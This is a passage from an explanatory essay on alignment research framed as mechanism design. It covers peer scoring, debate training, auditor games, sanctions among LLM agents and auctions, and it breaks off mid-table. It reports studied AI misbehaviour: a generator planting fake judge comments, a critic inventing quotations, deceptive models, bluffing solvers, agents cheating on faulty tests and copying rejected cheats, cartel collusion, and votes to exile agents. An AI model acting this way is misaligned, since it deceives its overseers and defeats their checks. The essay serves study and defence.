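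### Paying annotators to be honest and careful

Under the Borda count, people can gain by lying. In the example, the 60% who like A best get B if they are honest. If just over a third of them pretend to like B least, B's average falls below A's 1.2 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive when their labels train a reward model.

Using a median reduces the problem, because an exaggerated report shifts a median much less than an average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method that takes the median of several fitted models and is approximately strategy-proof.

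One contractor among hundreds has little influence on the result and probably little interest in it, so carelessness seems a bigger worry than strategic reporting, except where an organised group supplies many of the labels. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) treat both as one problem, in which annotators choose how hard to work and what to report.

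Paying annotators a bonus when they agree can make careful work worthwhile, but two annotators can earn more by always picking the first answer. Suppose a careful comparison takes effort that an annotator values at 8 cents, and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Two careful annotators agree 82% of the time, while one who guesses agrees with a careful colleague only 50% of the time. Care therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 32 percentage points, which is worth the effort if the bonus exceeds 25 cents (8 ÷ 0.32). Two annotators who always pick the first answer, however, agree every time and do no work.

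Manyika and colleagues want a payment scheme that rules out such uninformed agreement and rewards honesty and effort. They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it meets these three conditions, but they have not yet done so. Until someone does, a developer can mix in comparisons with known answers to catch annotators who agree without reading.

### Scoring models against their peers

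Peer scoring has the same difficulty when the participants are models. In the shipment example, the company could score two inspectors' reports against each other only because it knew what each inspector would believe. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a small language model supplies the probabilities instead.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read receives

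score = log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer)

where the source is the participant being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the source scores 2.3. If it lowers the probability to 1 in 2,000, the source scores −0.7. Every participant takes a turn as source with the others as targets. The method never consults the correct answer. It relies on the idea that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a misleading answer is little help in predicting anything.

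For the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model directly which answers were good worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

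The surprising claim is that a weaker expert can be better. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who could solve the case alone learns little from a witness, but one who is out of their depth depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does obvious damage. The correlations between the scores and whether individual answers were correct fit this explanation:

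| Size of the expert or judge | Peer score | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so someone who upgraded the expert to improve the method could reverse its effect. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why they turn negative.

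Size isn't the whole explanation either. In another test, two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same questions, one honestly and one deceptively. The honest copy scored higher on 77% of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert from the same family, 44% (below chance) with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

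The theoretical guarantees are stronger than these results. If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups whose beliefs differ. But both theorems address the case where one participant lies while the rest are honest. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict each other just as well, and an expert that had learned about the swap would reward them just as much.

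Something similar happened in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants. A single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. The scoring was more robust with a much smaller expert. So even deceivers who don't coordinate are a problem once they make up half the group. Copies of one model can also share an honest mistake, as Begin and colleagues found in their prediction market, and this makes their answers easier to predict from each other.

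How well the method works also depends heavily on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across topics and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore works best in subjects where developers can often check answers anyway. Before using it in another subject, a developer should collect some reliable answers there and check the scores against them.

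### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In an adversarial trial, each side looks for flaws in the other's case, so a jury can decide a matter it could not have investigated alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems similarly, by having them argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that pointing out a flaw would be easier than hiding it.

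Early tests of debate didn't train the debaters and gave mixed results. Debate helped human judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did, and it helped model judges mainly when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to debate and studied how this affected the judge.

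Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve competition mathematics problems, as the generator, and to attack the solutions, as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. If six of the votes were favourable, for example, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training that rewarded correct answers directly. In the two setups with a judge, they used the answer key only for measurement.

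| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and an answer key. Two percentage points is a small gain, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate as training continues is valuable.

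The unopposed generator learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the course of training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could monitor both signs without an answer key in any system that uses a model as a judge.

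With a critic present, the generator stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which was useful, but it also raised unhelpful quibbles about the wording of problems. When one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, it still learned to attack them because training rewarded it for doing so. In another test, the instructions told the generator to give wrong answers, and training overrode those too. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to remove than a goal the model has learned.

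#### When the critic fools the judge

In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting arguments to 150 words, but they think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

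They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

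In court, rules of evidence, penalties for perjury and professional bodies that can end a career discourage dishonesty, such as a lawyer inventing quotations. The training game had two sides argue but left out most of these safeguards. The word limit restored one small rule of procedure. A penalty for misquoting would be a sensible next one, since a program can check whether a quotation appears in the text.

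Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, used a similar design and got a less encouraging result. The generator became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to Wells and colleagues' choice of problems, most of which the model could solve before training. This is plausible, but nobody has yet run both designs on the same problems.

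Even so, in the main experiment debate made a recognised alignment problem easier, which few mechanisms in this field have done. The result so far is limited to mathematics, where a critic can point to an incorrect line. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question involves values or has no agreed answer.

### Why auditors stop auditing

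Audits also use one model to check another, but each inspection uses resources, so the auditor must choose when to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Becker's rule and adds that the auditor has its own incentives.

Suppose a model, the solver, gains 0.5 by bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, and loses 2 if an audit catches it. If the auditor checks more than 25% of answers, the solver loses on average by bluffing. The auditor gains 1 for each bluff it catches and loses 0.1 for each check, so it does better to stop checking once fewer than 10% of answers are bluffs. When it stops, the solver can gain by bluffing again.

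In the only equilibrium, the solver is honest 90% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the penalty to 4 halves the rate of checking but leaves honesty at 90%, because that figure depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching dishonesty would raise honesty to 95%. In laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues, human offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

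Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training.

#### The solver-auditor experiment

Both roles went to copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small programming model. The solver received a programming task and either wrote code or declined. If it wrote code, the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the code was correct. Agarwal and colleagues assigned a value to each outcome:

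| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong code, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct code, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong code, missed | −1.0 |

These values affected training only through a controller, which chose among eight tables of rewards. Some tables had larger penalties for bluffing, and others had larger rewards for the auditor. The controller trained both models for a while under one table, measured the average value on separate tasks, and chose again, favouring tables that had done well or that it had rarely tried. It repeated this 80 times.

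The first of three baselines trained the solver alone, with a reward of 1 for correct code and 0 otherwise. The second trained both models with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. The third kept the controller's default table throughout. All used the same number of training steps.

Agarwal and colleagues count a hallucination whenever the solver submits wrong code instead of declining. On held-out tasks, the hallucination rate fell from 62% to 29% with the controller, which is 52% lower than with the best baseline. The baselines all ended at 60 to 62%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 57% with the controller and 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a reduction of 32%.

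On LiveCodeBench, the solver also got fewer tasks right than the one trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. It made fewer mistakes there only because it declined more often. By the principal's own values, it did worse than the untrained model. It did choose well which tasks to decline. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt those tasks, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of all tasks. This is a real improvement for a user who would act on bad code, but a much smaller one than being able to solve more tasks.

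Simply rewarding caution didn't work. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver by itself and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining a task, it declined every task on LiveCodeBench.

The default table failed as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor found less to catch, and partway through training it was passing 99.7% of submissions. Anyone who saw only the number of reported errors would have thought the system was getting safer. A falling catch rate is good news only if the auditor is still checking submissions, so it makes sense to track how often it objects.

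It is less clear that the controller's choices caused the improvement. Over the 80 rounds it used each table between 8 and 11 times, and at the end it rated all eight almost equally, from 0.260 to 0.278. Picking tables at random would produce a similar pattern. Perhaps changing the rewards often enough keeps either model from settling into bad behavior, whichever table comes next. A run with random choices would test this, but none of the baselines picked tables at random. Each method also had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

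### Who settles the dispute

Unlike most alignment problems, the programming experiment had benchmark tests that could show whether the auditor was right. Critics have objected that many methods work once there is a reliable way to settle disputes, and that the hard part is getting good behaviour where nobody can check it.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that the judge needn't be perfect. In their extended model, it only has to condemn wrong answers more often than right ones, as long as the penalty is large enough. Suppose it condemns 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. When audited, a bluffer then receives 80% of the full penalty on average, and an honest solver receives 20%. The difference is only 60% of the penalty, so the auditor in the example must check 42% of answers instead of 25%.

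The requirement is hard to meet with a poor judge. If the judge condemns 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, a penalty of 2 can't deter bluffing even if the auditor checks everything. The penalty would have to exceed 5, and an honest solver would then lose more than 2 on average in each audit. A solver that could decline would probably do so.

They also propose sending a random sample of unflagged answers to the judge. An auditor can then no longer hide every error by staying silent, and the developer can penalise it for the errors the judge finds. This deals with a lazy or colluding auditor, but it doesn't correct the judge's own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their method needs an outside verdict and doesn't solve the problem of getting a reliable one.

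The calculation above also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same while the solver learns. In the debate experiment, the unaided judge got steadily worse because the generator learned what fooled it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such rates can drift, and they suggest debate as one way to settle disputes. The results from Kenton and colleagues give some reason to think a critic would slow the drift, at least in mathematics. Nobody has yet combined the two mechanisms in training.

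A developer can at least measure the drift by planting known errors, as with a group of auditors. If the planted answers imitate the style the solver has most recently learned, the share that the judge flags shows whether the penalty still deters the solver. The economist David Rahman showed that occasional planted violations can also keep a monitor honest.

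## Testing sanctions and shared-resource rules on AI agents

Most organisations that use AI agents can't retrain them. A company that buys its models from a developer, or runs a marketplace where other people's agents trade, can change only the rules those agents work under. It can test a rule by comparing matched groups of agents with and without the rule, as Törnberg proposed. If researchers have already tried the rule on people, the company can also compare its effect on agents with its effect on people.

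Tests should compare how much a sanction changes the behaviour of people and models, not just how they behave under it. Suppose people contribute 3 tokens to a common fund without a fine and 15 with one, while models contribute 15 either way. The two groups behave alike under the fine, but it has no effect on the models, so the result gives no reason to expect the fine to help with a less generous model.

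### One round of the public goods game

The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same moment how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes *c* therefore earns

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (tokens in the pot)

Each token a player contributes returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to that player, so each player earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

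| | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | – |
| Three contribute everything, one nothing | 24 | 44 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Many experiments add a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. In the middle row, the free rider gained 12 by not contributing. If each of the other three spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, which is less than the 32 from contributing. But each punisher would save 2 tokens by letting the others punish, so purely selfish players in a single round would never do it.

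People punish anyway. Without punishment, they typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses for comparison human experiments in which last-round contributions averaged 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

### Punishment that didn't work

Teo ran the ten-round game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Punishment slightly lowered final contributions at every size:

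| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

One reason is that the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who contributed more. Some people do this too, often in revenge for being punished, but Teo found almost no link among the models between receiving punishment in one round and handing it out in the next. The largest model did target low contributors, but contributions still didn't rise.

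A simpler explanation may be that the models didn't know they could be punished for contributing little. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution stage describe the pot and the earlier rounds but never mention punishment. If the models saw only those prompts when deciding what to contribute, they faced a different rule from the one people faced, and the result would be weak evidence about deterrence. The program that read the models' answers also counted any punishment decision it couldn't read as zero, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

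Even with better prompts, results from one small and fairly old model family could show only that a sanction which works on people need not work on every language model, not that sanctions fail on AI agents in general. The Qwen models mostly went on contributing even when the prompt announced the final round, whereas Teo notes that frontier models in another benchmark stop cooperating at that point. The newer models therefore seem to respond to future consequences in a way that Qwen 2.5 doesn't, and deterrence depends on that response. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, some newer models did respond to the size of a fine. Researchers should repeat the punishment game on current models, with prompts that explain both stages.

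### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group without sanctions. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

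| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

Llama contributed about as much as people and nearly always chose the same institution, but this may not show that sanctions carry over to AI agents. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama hardly punished at all. It might have contributed just as much with no sanctions available.

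The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that such models are worse at sustaining cooperation, and the results for o1-mini fit that conclusion well. The results for o3-mini are less clear, because its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

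At high effort, however, the o3-mini agents earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have brought their earnings to about 47.5 before punishment. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens (1 from the punisher and 3 from the agent punished), so the shortfall of about 10.5 implies that each agent punished others between two and three times a round. A designer who tracked only contributions would have missed this loss and thought the sanctions were working.

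### Contracts, mediators and reputations

More recent evidence suggests that reasoning isn't the main cause of free-riding. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including one with the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's caps. Without an added rule, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated.

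Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rule:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

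A contract for Bill and Rose might require that if only one of them gives their cap away, the one who keeps theirs pays the giver 2. Bill then gets 2 by giving and 1 by keeping, whatever Rose does. If she keeps her cap, the 2 he gets for giving is her payment. The same holds for Rose, so both do better by giving and the dilemma is gone. Alternatively, a mediator could promise to give each owner's cap to the other if both delegate the choice, and if only one does, to keep that owner's cap for them. Bill can't lose by delegating, since the mediator gives his cap away only when he is sure to get Rose's.

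Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can sustain cooperation among rational players, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include enough history. They also point out that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium. In practice, results differed a great deal between the rules. In the table below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

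| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without a rule, the few models that cooperate are driven out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that play badly are driven out instead. One of these is GPT-4o, which sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but picked at random "to stay unpredictable".

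Reputation is the most surprising failure, since people rely on it all the time. An earlier experiment, which used a rather different game, suggests that people give more when third parties return their kindness than when the recipient does. The models instead cooperated more when the recipient returned it. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and extra information about a partner's past reduced cooperation further.

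These scores are probably close to the best a contract could achieve, because the software enforced every contract at no cost and the payments were in the points that the models had been told to maximise. The experiment shows that current models can usually work out when a rule makes cooperation the higher-scoring choice. The models could also write such rules, since they proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and then voted on them.

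Repetition may also work less well in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies for three games of 20 rounds each, and simulated users who copy strategies that earn more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everybody did badly. Each strategy could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones. CoopEval's players were in groups of two or three and could see who had done what, so they could respond to a particular defector. In a large anonymous group, the only way to punish a free rider is to stop contributing, which hurts everyone.

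### Fines against a cartel

When the danger is collusion, a good rule has to break up cooperation. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models run two firms that sell the same two products. In this setup, known as Cournot competition, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so the two can collude by each making only that product, which gives each firm a monopoly.

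The test is based on an earlier study that set the price at 100 minus half the total output, with unit costs of 40 for a firm's cheaper product and 50 for its other product. If the firms compete, the equilibrium price is about 63 and each earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Each firm therefore gains about 356 a round from colluding, which is the gain to use in Becker's rule.

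Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second had a written ban in the prompt. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion in the output figures and gave offenders a warning, then fines and, if necessary, a suspension from the market. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%. With the profits given above, a first fine would cost a colluding firm 630, which deters collusion if the chance of being fined is above 56%. A second-level fine would cost 1,350, which deters collusion if the chance is above 26%.

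| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

Each figure is based on 90 runs. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This seems to conflict with Okamoto and colleagues' finding that ten of twelve models always obeyed a plain command. The results may differ because buying from an uncertified supplier is an obvious violation, whereas making more of your cheaper product is normal business and becomes collusion only as part of a pattern.

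It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Each round, the firms also read a notice that gave their status and explained how to recover from a penalty. No condition tested the notices without the fines. The program detected collusion partly by measuring how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the researchers scored the result with the same two measures, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have counted as a success. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines account for some of that fall. The price that customers paid would be a better measure.

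### Agents that make their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out eight principles shared by the ones that lasted. Three of them come up repeatedly in work on AI agents:

- **Collective choice.** The people a rule affects can take part in changing it.
- **Monitoring.** Somebody who answers to the users, or is one of them, checks how much each person takes.
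- **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.

The other five are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, cheap ways to settle disputes, outside authorities that let users organise themselves, and several layers of organisation for large resources. The Cournot experiment had monitoring and graduated sanctions, but the firms had no say in the rules.

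Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested collective choice in a simulated fishery where agents could also punish each other. In the full version, agents voted on a shared norm and learned from their peers' success. Without either feature, groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a possible 50 before the fish ran out or an agent starved. Adding only peer learning raised the average to 17.6, while adding only voting raised it to 27.1. Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3. Every version allowed punishment, so the comparison doesn't show whether punishment had any effect.

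*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave agents much more power. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. After every harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 fish every round and need only 35. Agents propose laws as short computer programs, see a preview of what each would do, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round.

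The main measure is whether a group reaches the end without anyone starving. A group can pass this test by exiling a member, so it doesn't mean that everybody stayed. Rehm ran 40 groups in each condition, using eight models:

| Lake | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

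The improvement in the first row has a *p*-value of 0.035, which would normally count as significant. But Rehm ran six tests of this kind, and if they were independent, there would be a 26% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. Correcting for this raises the *p*-value to 0.211. It would be reasonable to repeat the experiment with more groups, but it is too early to conclude that self-government helps when fish are plentiful. There was no clear gain when fish were scarce.

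In the worst case, the lake yields only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. The agents recognized this and often proposed laws to remove someone. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named the agents to be exiled made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed. Voting makes such laws hard to pass because the agents facing exile also vote. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival in the worst case only to 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

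Giving the group a reserve of 100 units helped more, raising survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. The lake falls 7 units short each round, so the reserve could cover all 12 rounds if the agents passed a law to share it out. In ten of the 40 groups, all five agents survived. Letting the models reason at length also raised survival to 27.5%, but every group that succeeded did so by removing members.

The votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. Rehm took one exile law and changed only when it would take effect. When the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would come later and the preview showed no effects, 55% were. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had noticed it. Nobody has given people the same ballot, and they might well vote the same way. Either way, anyone who lets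 agents vote on rules should test several versions of the ballot first.

### Cheating that survives rejection

Public punishment can deter people who only hear about it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade writing code just to pass a test. Agents in teams could also read a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled with whether the system had accepted it.

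When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. When the file included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still cheated, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw those cheats then cheated themselves.

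A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. In this respect, the file is more like published instructions for a crime than news of a conviction. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the cheating from spreading.

The incentives were also weak. Where a program assigned the labels, honest code failed the faulty test and was rejected too, so an agent lost nothing by copying a rejected cheat instead of being honest. The results show that rejection alone is a poor deterrent, but they don't show what a further penalty for cheating would do, especially if agents were also rewarded for reporting the faulty test.

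Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file showed a cheat without a label, but 82% cheated when the system had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, honest agents either kept quiet or posted warnings. Three rounds after the first copies appeared, 30% of agents were cheating in the quiet networks, compared with 12% in those with warnings.

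The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A company therefore has to run the experiment on the models it plans to use, and again when it replaces them.

It is harder to say how often cheating spreads this way outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. But the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mainly have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

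### Rules that depend on other agents

These studies use such different models, games and instructions that comparing their main results would be misleading. Comparisons within a study are safer, and the most useful one is in CoopEval, where rules rank higher the less they depend on the other players. A good contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the others do. A mediator makes delegating safe, but helps only if others delegate too. Repetition works if one particular partner responds to what you did, while reputation works only if strangers respond to it.

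The same distinction explains most of the other results. In the Cournot market, a program imposed the fines, so a firm that colluded could expect to lose money whatever its rival did. In Teo's game, punishment depended on the other players, who made contributing more expensive at three model sizes. Reputation failed in CoopEval because the models didn't reward partners with a good record. The exile laws needed votes from agents who stood to lose by them.

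People often spend their own money to punish free riders and refuse to deal with cheats, and many human institutions would collapse if they stopped. Rules that rely on this unpaid enforcement are the most likely to fail when the participants are AI agents. Rules have a better chance if a program can enforce them, though only against violations the program can detect.

There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty tests without any reward, and the fishery groups that lasted longer after voting on a norm. Some models will follow a rule that doesn't benefit them. But this depends on the model rather than the rule, so a designer who relies on it should expect the result to change with the next model.

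A short trial can reveal the problem before a rule goes into use. The designer runs a few dozen rounds and uses the logs to compare what agents earned on average when they obeyed the rule and when they broke it, counting only the penalties that other agents actually imposed. If agents didn't earn more by obeying, the rule needs changing. If they did earn more by obeying but still broke the rule, the designer next checks whether the text they saw when deciding left out the penalty.

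## Testing auctions and matching rules on AI agents

Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is a self-interested agent's best strategy whatever the other participants do, so a tester knows in advance how a competent agent should act. The tester can then ask separately whether the incentive guarantee holds for AI agents and whether the agents act on it. When punishment failed to raise contributions in Teo's public goods game, nobody could say what each model should have contributed, because that depended on how the others would punish. In a second-price auction, an agent that knows the rules, knows what the item is worth to it and wants to maximise its profit should bid exactly that amount, and any other bid is a mistake.

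Suppose the item is worth 30 to the agent. The table shows what it gains from three possible bids.

| Agent's bid | Top rival bid is 25 | Top rival bid is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | −5 |

Bidding 24 can miss a bargain and bidding 40 can mean overpaying, whether or not the bidder is human.

In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bid of 30 gains nothing. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum, each bidder in equilibrium bids two-thirds of its value, or 20 here. Many of models' mistakes in second-price auctions look like first-price bidding.

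### Why a rising price makes honesty obvious

People often miss the argument in the table. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. A rule meets this standard if, at every point where a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome from following that strategy is at least as good as the best outcome from departing.

The sealed-bid auction fails this test. The worst outcome of bidding 30 is a gain of 0, which is less than the best outcome of bidding 40, a gain of 30 if the rivals bid nothing. The bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see that 40 is a mistake.

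Now suppose the price starts at zero and rises in small steps. At each step the bidders decide whether to stay or leave for good, and the last one remaining pays the price at which the previous bidder dropped out. The result is the same as in a second-price auction if everyone is honest, but each decision is easier because a bidder never has to think about what the others might do. At a price of 20, a bidder who values the item at 30 gains nothing by leaving and can't lose by staying with a plan to leave at 30. Once the price reaches 30, staying can't gain the bidder anything.

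### Sealed bids and rising prices

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether this helps AI agents. They deliberately chose four older models that still made mistakes. Each auction had three bidders, with values between $0 and $49. In the rising-price auction, the price went up in 50-cent steps, and the software didn't reveal when a rival left.

| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, rising price |
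|---|---|---|
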